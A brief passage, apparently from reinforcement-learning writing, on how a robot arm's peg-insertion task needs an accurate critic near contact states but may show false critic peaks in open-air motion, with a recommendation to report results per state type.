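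One task can contain all three cases. A robot arm inserting a peg may need a sharp critic in the few states where the peg meets the hole, while its critic may have false peaks in the many states where the arm moves through open air. Results should therefore be reported separately for each kind of state.
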